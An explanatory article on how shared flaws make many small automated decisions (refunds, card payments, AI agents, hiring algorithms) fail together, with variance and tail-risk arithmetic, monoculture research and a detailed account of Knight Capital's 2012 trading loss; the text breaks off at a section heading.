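# Correlated errors that turn many small automated decisions into one large loss

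## Why automated decisions were expected to fail one at a time

An automated decision is a choice that software makes and carries out without a person approving it, such as whether to accept a card payment, which advertisement to show on a web page, whether to buy a hundred shares, or whether to refund a customer. Banks, advertising companies, trading firms and government agencies make very large numbers of these decisions. Some now use AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions, such as sending payments or changing files, as well as giving answers. All of these systems make mistakes, and the mistakes are called correlated errors when they tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause or influence one another. An error that costs almost nothing once can become expensive when software repeats it thousands of times before anyone stops it.

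The people who removed human reviewers from these processes expected each wrong decision to cause only a small loss, errors to be independent, and someone to notice soon if the error rate changed. Errors are independent when one wrong decision doesn't make another more or less likely, so they average out over many decisions. A process can meet one of these conditions and badly fail another.

### Why review looked like a waste of money

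A hypothetical retailer uses software to decide 10,000 refund claims a day. The software gets 1% of them wrong, and each error loses the retailer $50, so the average loss per claim is 50 cents. Paying a clerk $30 an hour to spend two minutes checking each claim would cost a dollar per claim. Checking every claim would therefore cost $10,000 a day to prevent $5,000 of losses, even if the clerk caught every error.

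*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the general rule for when to automate a decision, assuming the model's stated probabilities are accurate. The expected cost of an automatic decision is the probability that it is wrong times the cost of that error, which is either a missed "yes" or a false alarm. Human review costs a fixed fee. The cheapest policy automates cases with probabilities near 0 or 1 and sends those in between to a person. As errors become less expensive, this middle range narrows until it disappears.

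The proof assumes a reviewer who never errs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, replaces that assumption with a loss that remains after review, and caps the share of documents that the available staff can review. Both changes leave less work for reviewers. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether review is still worthwhile depends on how the cost of checking an output compares with the cost of producing it. A tool that copies fields out of forms is worth using even if a person checks all its output, while in work that needs judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

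Card payments fit the expectation about as well as anything does. Card issuers approve or block each payment within moments, and some frauds get through. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent. That is 0.015%, or about one in 6,500, and the average fraudulent payment was €76. The rate stayed between 0.014% and 0.016% in every half-year from 2022 to 2024, so a bank can budget for the losses.

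In online advertising, people moved their attention from single decisions to averages. Engineers tested changes to ad placement software by running controlled experiments on live traffic. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes this practice and its main limit, the volume of traffic available for experiments. Zhou and Shariat (2016), in *Finding Needle in a Million Metrics*, described a system at the advertising company Turn that picks out representative measurements and alerts engineers when one of them changes, with nobody looking at individual auctions.

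The evidence on share trading is more mixed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) reports that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but it also cites studies suggesting that some types may make periods of unusual stress worse.

### The independent case in numbers

If the refund errors are independent, the retailer should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 wrong refunds a day, for a loss of $5,000. The actual number will vary, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of an ordinary departure from the average. For independent yes-or-no errors, the standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of decisions and p is the chance that each is wrong. Here that gives √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or just under 10 wrong refunds, which is about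 $500.

Even a very bad day is therefore only moderately worse than average. On the usual bell-curve approximation, a one-in-a-thousand day is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, with 131 wrong refunds and a loss of about $6,500. The chance of 200 wrong refunds in a day, double the average, is less than one in 10¹⁶. If the retailer ever saw such a day, it would be sensible to conclude that the assumptions were wrong.

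The averaging gets better with scale, because the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions and the standard deviation only with its square root:

| Decisions | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $500 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 | 1% |

Insurers and casinos rely on the law of large numbers. The same law explains why firms were comfortable removing review as they automated. The more decisions a firm automated, the more predictable its losses looked.

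Errors can be correlated even when their average rate is steady, though, as European card payments illustrate. Half a year of these payments contains roughly 8.5 million frauds. If those were independent events with a fixed probability, the count would typically vary by about 2,900, or 0.03%. The gap between a rate of 0.014% and one of 0.016% is at least 6% even after allowing for rounding, about two hundred times that variation. Something moves the rate for millions of payments at once. The EBA and ECB mention one possible cause, fraudsters who test large volumes of card numbers. Banks can tolerate these swings because they involve little money.

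### Noticing that the error rate has changed

Detection time runs from the first wrong decision a flaw causes until someone halts the software, even if someone noticed the flaw earlier.

Errors are easier to monitor when they are frequent, at least if their results come back quickly. Suppose a clerk audits a random 500 of the 10,000 refunds each day. At a 1% error rate, the clerk finds about five wrong ones, give or take two. If the rate doubles, the clerk finds about ten, which could be chance on a single day. After a week, the clerk has found about 70 instead of the expected 35. That difference is nearly six standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. A flaw that made most refunds wrong would show up in the first few files the clerk opened.

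A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that because of such delays, no statistical method can certify the current error rate without some assumption about how fast that rate can change. The bank's existing records would look the same whether every automatic approval still awaiting its outcome was sound or every one was a fraud. Assuming that the rate does not change at all, which past records cannot confirm, Deng's method could automate 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases on three public sets of financial-crime data, using simulated audits.

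The European Union has written most of the three-part expectation into law, for a slightly different check. Strong customer authentication is the extra step, such as entering a code sent to a phone, that payers take to prove who they are. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment firm may skip that step for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. It may also skip the step for larger card payments if its measured fraud rate is at most 0.13% of value for payments up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. For payments at the top of each band, those ceilings equal average fraud of 13, 15 and 5 cents per payment. A firm must report immediately if its rate exceeds a ceiling, and must stop using this second exemption in the affected band once the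 rate has been too high for two consecutive quarters.

The regulation sets conditions on payment size, the measured fraud rate and the duty to stop, but none on whether frauds share a cause. A moderate rise in fraud can continue for half a year before the duty to stop applies. Legislators seem content with this design, since the agreed text of the successor law keeps the exemptions for low-value and low-risk payments, according to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*.

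### The one large decision behind the small ones

The same program makes all 10,000 refund decisions. The retailer chose that program, its threshold and the policy text it applies, and those choices affect every claim until somebody changes them. A shared flaw is a defect in a component (code, formula, model, instruction or data) that many decisions depend on. When a shared flaw affects many decisions in the same period, the event is a common shock. The law of large numbers does not reduce the risk of choosing a flawed program, because the retailer makes that choice once and has nothing to average it with.

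The cost comparison that justified removing the clerks doesn't account for errors that happen together, because it compares only averages. As long as each refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average loss is $5,000 a day, whether the wrong refunds are spread out over time or happen all at once. The only difference is how much the daily loss varies around that average.

Human clerks were never fully independent, because they worked from the same manual and a mistake in it reached all of them. But fifty clerks interpret a manual in somewhat different ways, work slowly, and sometimes complain to a supervisor that a rule makes no sense. A program applies its rule identically to every case, as fast as the hardware allows.

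AI agents add to the list of shared components. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) names the base model, the standard prompts, the tool definitions, and the document collections that agents search, and recommends that firms keep each of these under version control and independent review. As a modelling assumption, it treats the failures of agents on one base model as almost perfectly correlated, so that a firm should add up their possible losses with no discount for having many agents. In one measurement, reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks. They failed together on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

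Correlated losses and heavy-tailed losses are different things. Losses are heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding a given size falls so slowly with size that a few events make up much of the total. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, Gomes (2026) studied a different kind of cost, simulating the weekly usage of 10,000 independent subscribers to an AI service. Each cost the provider about $30 on average and never more than $1,000. When individual usage had a thin tail, the one-in-a-hundred week cost $304,045, against an expected $300,019. When a few subscribers could use vastly more than the others, it cost $309,685, still only about 3% above the average. The total stayed close to its average despite the heavy tail because usage was independent and each subscriber's cost was capped.

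If every refund decision instead went wrong at once, the retailer would lose $500,000 that day, a hundred times the average. This is its exposure for one day, the most it can lose before something stops the decisions. Correlation pushes losses towards this limit, but heavy tails also require something else, such as detection times or business volumes that vary enormously from one event to the next. Gomes reports that there are no historical loss data from which to estimate how strongly a common shock would link the costs of AI services.

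### One organisation or many

A shared flaw can cause damage at two scales. At one, a single organisation repeats its own error, as the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012. The organisation's volume of business limits the damage, its staff can in principle see all of it, and they can switch the software off.

The same error can also reach many organisations when they all use one supplier's component. The extreme form is an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. Each organisation may see a modest loss of its own, and nobody sees the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attributes 80% of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which many products are built, to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A flaw at one of them could therefore spread quickly to every application built on its service. The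 paper adds that each provider keeps several families of models that fail in different ways, which reduces this risk.

Changing supplier may reduce risk less than a buyer hopes. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that two vendors can sell services built on the same underlying model, and using both then does nothing to spread the risk from that model. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since one correction by the provider repairs it for every insurer that adopts the new version. The shared risk is awkward to price because its trigger is not an outside event. Insurers know how to handle hurricanes and pandemics, which come from outside and do damage in proportion to their measurable strength, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that correlation through a common model arises through a different mechanism.

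Failures within one firm and failures across many firms need separate evidence. When a firm loses heavily through its own faulty code, the loss shows that repeating an error is dangerous, but not whether a hundred firms would fail together.

Several kinds of evidence are available, and each is incomplete. Case histories can show that one flaw caused a large loss, how long it ran and who paid, but not how common such losses are, because investigators write up disasters and seldom the flaws that somebody caught early. Controlled experiments can measure how often two models make the same mistake on the same task, or how a group of agents behaves in a simulated market, but not what the mistakes would cost a real business. Incident records come from real use but omit whatever nobody noticed or reported. Insurers' prices and exclusions show what people with money at stake believe about many clients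 failing together, though for AI those beliefs are based on very little loss experience.

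## How a shared flaw changes the size of the total loss

Even slight correlation between errors undoes the averaging that made the retailer's losses look predictable. The software still decides 10,000 refund claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong on average, and each mistake still costs $50, but the mistakes now tend to fall on the same days.

### What a correlation of 0.01 does

Score each claim 1 if the software gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The number of wrong refunds in a day is the sum of these scores. The variance of a sum, which is the square of its standard deviation, has a part for each score on its own and a part for each pair of scores that tend to move together. If errors are independent, the pairs contribute nothing. If every pair has the same correlation ρ (0 for no connection, 1 for errors that always coincide), the variance is

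N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

where N is the number of decisions and p is the chance that each is wrong. The retailer's 10,000 claims form about 50 million pairs, so a correlation too weak to notice in any one pair can dominate the total.

If ρ = 0.01, learning that one refund was wrong raises the chance that any other refund that day was wrong from 1% to about 2%. The bracket equals about 101, and its square root is about 10, so the standard deviation grows tenfold, from 10 wrong refunds to 100, or from $500 to $5,000. The standard deviation is now as large as the average. Dividing N by the bracket gives about 99, so the total loss varies about as much as it would if the retailer decided only 99 independent claims a day, at about $5,000 each.

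Adding more claims barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent decisions can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Decisions | Standard deviation as a share of expected loss, ρ = 0 | The same, ρ = 0.001 | The same, ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent decisions, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 104% | 140% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 33% | 100% | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 31% | 100% | 100 |

### A day when every decision is wrong

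The formula describes errors that are slightly more likely to occur together. A common shock is more extreme. Suppose that on one random day in 1,000, a bad update makes the software get every refund wrong until staff fix it overnight. On the other 999 days, the software has its usual 1% error rate.

The average daily loss is 0.999 × $5,000 + 0.001 × $500,000, or about $5,500. The chance of at least one day with a $500,000 loss in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%.

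The shared flaw raises the average error rate only from 1% to 1.1%, and that is an average over centuries. In 69% of years the bad day doesn't happen, and the retailer's records look just like those of a retailer whose software has no such flaw. To be 95% confident from experience alone that bad days are rarer than one day in 1,000, the retailer would need more than eight years without one, on software that didn't change in that time.

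Even at $5,500 a day, the average loss is far below the cost of the clerks. The retailer has reason to worry only if it could not easily pay $500,000 at once, and the average doesn't show whether it could.

The correlation coefficient also obscures the danger, although less completely. This shock corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09, but very different businesses can have the same ρ. A retailer whose error rate is zero on half its days and 2% on the other half has a ρ of about 0.01 and loses about $10,000 on a bad day. A retailer with a steady 1% error rate, except for one day in 10,000 (about once in 27 years) when every refund is wrong, has about the same ρ but loses $500,000 on its bad day. Estimating how bad a day can be therefore requires examining the shock directly.

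### Why a larger group of agents does not remove the risk

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, is a better measure for this purpose. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) worked out how it changes as a group of AI agents grows. They are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but their preliminary paper gives their own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

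Each agent's loss can be modeled as the sum of two parts. One part is independent of the other agents and averages μ. The other is a common shock that occurs with probability p_sys and adds a loss of M to every agent at once. As the group grows, the independent parts average out to μ, but the shock doesn't average out because all the agents suffer it in the same cases. In a very large group, the average loss per agent is therefore close to μ in most cases and close to M + μ in a fraction p_sys of them.

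Now look only at the worst 5% of cases. In the paper's notation the cutoff is τ = 0.95, and the worst cases make up a share 1 − τ of the total. If shocks happen in no more than 5% of cases, all of them fall among the worst 5%, where they make up a share p_sys/(1 − τ). Expected shortfall therefore settles at

M · p_sys / (1 − τ) + μ

while the ordinary average loss is only M · p_sys + μ. The size of the group appears in neither expression.

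In their illustration, Nagaraj and Lee set M to 1, μ to 0.15 and the chance of a shock to 3%. Shocks make up three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, expected shortfall settled at 0.752. When they removed the shock, it fell towards the average as they added agents.

The same formula gives the retailer an expected shortfall of about $14,900 for the worst 5% of days. This is the average of 50 days in every 1,000, of which one costs $500,000 and the other 49 cost about $5,000 each, so no real day has a loss close to the average. For the worst 0.1% of days, expected shortfall is $500,000. The same risk can therefore look moderate or ruinous depending on which cutoff a firm reports.

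*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure losses that AI agents cause, derives a similar floor for the variance. It considers a failed model update that has probability q and affects all insured jobs at once. As the number of jobs grows, the variance of the average loss per job approaches q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the average loss during a failed update and the average loss otherwise. For the retailer, the standard deviation therefore never falls below about $1.56 per claim, nearly three times the average loss of 55 cents, however many claims it handles.

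These results assume that the independent losses have a finite variance and that a shock adds a fixed amount to each agent's loss, averaging M across the group in the headline formula. If only half the agents used the flawed component, the shock's contribution would halve, and expected shortfall in the illustration would be 0.45. Releasing an update to a few agents first limits losses in this way. The parameters are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the probability of a shock, which is the hardest to estimate. If that probability were 1% instead of 3%, expected shortfall would be 0.35. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a firm may have seen at most one group-wide failure in its history. The formula implies that the floor exists, but nobody yet has the data to estimate its height for a real group of agents.

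### Agents that respond to one another

So far the agents have ignored one another. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to what others do, as when a trading agent sells because other agents are selling. They add to each agent's loss a fraction λ of the average loss of the rest. Averaging over the whole group gives

average loss = (shock + independent losses) + λ × average loss

and solving for the average loss divides the bracketed part by 1 − λ. Responding to one another therefore multiplies the group's loss by 1/(1 − λ). If agents pass on half of what they see, the loss doubles. In the paper's illustration, λ = 0.6 raises expected shortfall from 0.75 to 1.875.

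In this model, agents' responses to each other are much less dangerous when there is no common shock to amplify. They raise the average loss, but the independent losses still average out, so a large group's total loss stays close to its average, with no tail of extreme losses.

Agents that share no components can still have an expected shortfall well above their average loss if they respond more strongly in bad conditions. Nagaraj and Lee give every agent a different model and no shared prompt or tool, and set λ to 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in the 3% of cases when conditions are poor. Expected shortfall is 0.292, which is 0.119 above the average of 0.173. Buying models from more suppliers would not reduce this gap. Splitting the agents into separate groups, each facing its own conditions, would reduce it slowly, to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. This is rarely possible in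 markets, because a disorderly day usually affects everyone.

The result depends on λ rising under stress, which the paper describes as a conjecture that no experiment had tested. It would also be hard to confirm from loss records, because losses that rise together could come from a shared component or from agents copying one another, and the totals don't show which. An experimenter would have to change which agents can communicate and see whether the losses still move together.

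### Correlated losses need not be heavy-tailed

The shock causes the retailer a very large loss, but the retailer's daily losses are not heavy-tailed because they cannot exceed its $500,000 exposure.

The power law, or Pareto tail, is a common kind of heavy tail. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) defines it as a tail in which the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. If α is 1.5, for example, doubling x divides that chance by about 2.8, whether x goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The chance falls much faster when the tail is thin, as it is for exponentially distributed losses.

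Whether a shared flaw produces one or the other depends on how the loss builds up and how it ends. If the chance that somebody notices the flaw in the next hour is the same however long it has been running, detection time has an exponential distribution. The average detection time is then 1/d, where d is the rate of detection.

If the flaw loses money at a steady c dollars an hour, the total loss exceeds x only if the flaw lasts longer than x/c hours. The probability of that is e^(−dx/c), so the total has a thin tail. The software that gets every refund wrong fits this case because one wrong refund doesn't cause another.

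If the loss instead starts at L₀ and grows exponentially at rate g, it exceeds x only if the flaw runs for longer than ln(x/L₀)/g hours. The chance of that is

(x/L₀)^(−d/g)

which is a power law with exponent d/g. The loss grows exponentially with time while the chance of remaining undetected shrinks exponentially with time, and the combination leaves a power of x. Statisticians have known this mechanism for a century. Aschwanden (2015), in *Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics*, traces it to work by Willis and Yule in 1922 on the geographical distribution of plants and animals, and uses it to model solar flares.

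This example compares a steady flaw with a growing one. Both take six hours to detect on average, and the average loss is $120,000 for each. The steady flaw costs $20,000 an hour, close to what the retailer would lose if every refund went wrong around the clock. The growing flaw costs $40,000 at the start, and its total then doubles about every six hours, which gives an exponent of 1.5.

| Chance that the loss exceeds | Steady loss | Growing loss |
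|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 44 |
| $1 million | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 125 |
| $4 million | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

The two flaws look similar for losses up to half a million dollars, and a firm with a few dozen incidents on record might not be able to tell them apart. The formulas in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a general survey, imply that the largest 1% of growing losses would account for about 22% of the money lost to growing losses. For steady losses, the figure is under 6%. If detection took nine hours on average instead of six, the exponent would fall to 1 and the theoretical average of the growing losses would be infinite. In practice, the firm's recorded average would keep jumping as larger losses occurred, so past losses would be a poor guide for budgeting.

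The result also holds under weaker assumptions. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) extends the mechanism to growth that varies randomly and depends on its own past. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) shows that detection time need not be exactly exponentially distributed, as long as the chance of very long times falls off exponentially.

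Exponential growth requires errors that cause further errors. Several agents might take one agent's wrong output as input, act on it and pass it on. Nagaraj and Lee model a fault that spreads this way through a network of agents. The outbreak stays small if each affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average. Above one, it can reach a large share of the group, about 80% when the average is two. Growth slows as the fault runs out of agents to reach, so a power law describes only losses well below the size of the whole group.

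A loss can also have a heavy tail without any such growth. Some flaws are obvious within minutes, while others produce plausible errors that nobody questions for years. If the detection rate varies between flaws, and some have rates close to zero, detection times can have a power-law tail. This happens, for example, when the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative. Even if losses accumulate at a steady rate, the total is then heavy-tailed, because the worst cases come from the flaws that are hardest to detect. Similarly, when one flaw affects firms or payments of very different sizes, a few huge ones can make up most of the total.

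When a loss grows over time, faster detection makes very large losses less likely. If the average detection time in the example fell from six hours to three, the exponent would double to 3, and the chance of losing more than $1 million would fall from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 15,600. A limit that always applies sets a maximum loss. If the firm stopped the software every 24 hours and restarted it only after reconciling its accounts, the growing loss could never exceed about $576,000. Limits on payments, trading positions or daily budgets also cap exposure. Aschwanden finds a comparable cutoff in physical data, where the finite size of a system rules out events above a certain size. A cap doesn't remove the correlation, so all the decisions can still go wrong together, and it helps only if it keeps working when the software fails.

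### When a more accurate model leaves everyone worse off

In all of these examples, sharing a component does harm because something goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can also do harm when nothing goes wrong, even if it is more accurate than anything else its users have.

In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates, and they choose in a random order. Each firm either relies on its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates with some error, or buys a ranking from a single algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but if both firms buy its ranking, they get the same one. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The measure of success is the total quality of the people hired.

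The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that an independent opinion has value, meaning that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking is on average better than that ranking's runner-up. The second is that a firm choosing second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves a strong candidate behind. Under these conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does, even though the firms would hire better people if both relied on recruiters.

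The proof relies on a tipping point in the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a recruiter, a firm whose rival used it would prefer its own recruiter, whose opinion is independent. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so it would lose nothing by going back to its recruiter. If its rival then went back too, the firm would gain because it would face weaker competition. At the tipping point, both firms therefore do better if both use recruiters. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers it, but together they still do worse than they would with recruiters.

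How often sharing a ranking does harm depends on the kind of error in the rankings. The conditions for harm always hold in the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the more pairs of candidates they put in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in scoring them follow a bell curve, but can fail with 15 candidates and a sharper-peaked distribution of errors. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The harm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the people hired are worth about 4% less than those recruiters would have hired. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm makes both firms better off.

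*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as candidates' values are never negative and each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The proof compares an equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its source alone, with the best possible arrangement, and follows the candidate each firm would hire in that arrangement. If firms that choose earlier in the equilibrium take enough of these candidates to make up at least half of the best total, the bound holds immediately. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come. Each firm whose candidate is still available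 could then switch alone to the source it uses in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together must already be getting more than half of the best total. Kleinberg and his co-authors call the result reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half of the value, which would be a disaster for most businesses. If sources can be systematically wrong about pairs of candidates, the possible loss has no limit.

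Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), they point out that separate recruiters and separate algorithms also make correlated mistakes, because they share prejudices and training data, so the alternative to a shared model is less independent than the theory assumes. They also argue that one algorithm could combine many judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates hired better people than firms that each used a different one of those estimates. Firms that all relied on the same single estimate did worst.

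They think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it can hinder learning. If everyone uses the same information and picks whatever looks best so far, a good option that starts with a run of bad luck may never get another trial. They prove that over a long enough period, a single pool of information is more likely to miss the better of two options than several separate pools. They defend the combined algorithm on the average quality of decisions, which does not address the risk of common shocks. A defect in the code that averages the estimates would reach every firm that used the algorithm.

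Some applicants do better when firms rank them with the same model. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), every applicant who gets a job under a shared ranking gets their favourite firm, because anyone who passes one firm's test passes them all. With separate rankings, applicants are less likely to get their first choice. But the shared ranking gives some applicants a lower chance of getting any job. The number of jobs is fixed in the paper's model, so a shared ranking changes who is left out but not how many.

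Hiring has a feature that refund decisions lack: when one firm hires a candidate, nobody else can. A retailer that adopts a more accurate refund model takes nothing away from other retailers. For decisions of that kind, the case against sharing depends on how much society minds errors that happen together. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) puts numbers on this. It adds to the cost of each decision's own error a penalty, with weight w, for errors that many decisions share. Let r₁ be the average error of the more accurate of two models, r₂ that of the other, and ρ the correlation between errors made with the same model. With many users, moving some of them to the less accurate model reduces the total loss when

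w > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

If the second model's error is 10% larger, ρ is 0.5, and the two models make unrelated errors, diversifying is worthwhile once w exceeds 0.1. If their errors have a covariance of 0.4 (in units where r₁ is 1), w must exceed 0.5, and at a covariance of 0.5 or more, diversifying is never worthwhile. The value of a second supplier therefore depends on how often real models make the same mistakes, which experiments have begun to measure.

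Training several models on the same data may not make their errors independent, as diversification requires. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several models all misjudge the same person. Suppose each of three models misjudges an applicant 10% of the time. If they learned from separate datasets, all three would do so only 0.1% of the time. If they learned from one dataset and the errors come from its gaps, for example because it happens to contain nobody from the applicant's small group, all three fail together close to 10% of the time, and retraining on the same data changes almost nothing. Retraining helps when the errors come from random choices made during training. For errors caused by gaps in the data, the paper proves that more data is necessary in the worst case, and that the amount required grows with the logarithm of how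 rare the joint failure has to be.

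## Knight Capital in 2012 and Zillow in 2021: one flaw, losses borne by the firm

In 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. On the morning of 1 August its software made trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $115 per trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

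### An old function on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system, split them into smaller orders and sent those to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where SMARS could still call it.

While Power Peg was in use, a counter counted the shares traded and stopped the code once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have sent orders endlessly if anything had called it, but nothing did, so the defect did no harm for seven years.

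In July 2012 Knight's programmers wrote code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. They meant it to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would put an order into the new scheme on servers that had the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that didn't.

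Knight began installing the new code on eight servers, a few at a time, on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing the code in stages tested very little, because the scheme it was written for did not open until 1 August.

### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff in response to customer orders for early trading. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30, each naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

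When the market opened, seven servers handled the new scheme's orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending small orders for each customer order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass that information to the router.

Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up. They spent the next 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so customer orders sent there now set off the same runaway trading as on the eighth.

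By the time Knight stopped the router, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74.

### What each wrong trade cost

The $115 is the $460 million loss divided by 4 million trades. An average trade was for about 100 shares, worth roughly $1,700, and a clerk who made one such trade by mistake would have caused no alarm. Single errors were cheap, as expected, but they were not independent. All the wrong trades came from the same flaw, a defective function that customers' orders triggered.

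Relying on someone to notice in time also failed. People did notice, and forty-five minutes is quick for an organisation that has to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, but Knight was making roughly 1,500 trades a second and losing about $10 million a minute.

The $115 was partly a result of repetition. One stray purchase of 100 shares, sold again a minute later, would normally cost a few dollars. Knight's orders pushed prices against the firm, so each trade made the next one more expensive. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

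### What a working limit would have saved

Knight's limits were in the wrong places or unconnected to trading. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the software did not stop orders when the account passed it. The main monitoring screen relied on a person to watch it, did not display the limits, raised no alarms and ran late when trading was heavy. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 customer orders, because customers had sent them before the opening for the opening auction. The router did not compare the orders it sent out with the orders it had received. Yet the firm knew how to build an automatic control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they lost too much.

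A rough estimate of the savings is possible if the position of $6.65 billion (purchases and sales together) grew evenly over 45 minutes, and if Knight would have lost the same 6.9% on a smaller position:

| Limit that stops all orders | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
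| None, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Trading probably started more slowly than this and sped up once all eight servers were faulty, so the real times would have been longer. The losses would probably have been smaller, because a smaller position moves prices less. Even a loose limit of $1 billion would have prevented about 85% of the loss. But a firm that handles a tenth of the market would sometimes hit a tight limit of $2 million on an ordinary morning and have to turn good orders away. Comparing outgoing shares with the customer's order would have avoided this trade-off by stopping each order at the first surplus trade.

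Knight's staff could also have switched the router off without understanding the fault. If they had done so after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million by the same arithmetic. The firm had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the technicians in charge of the response were trying to repair it.

### A rule that was already in force

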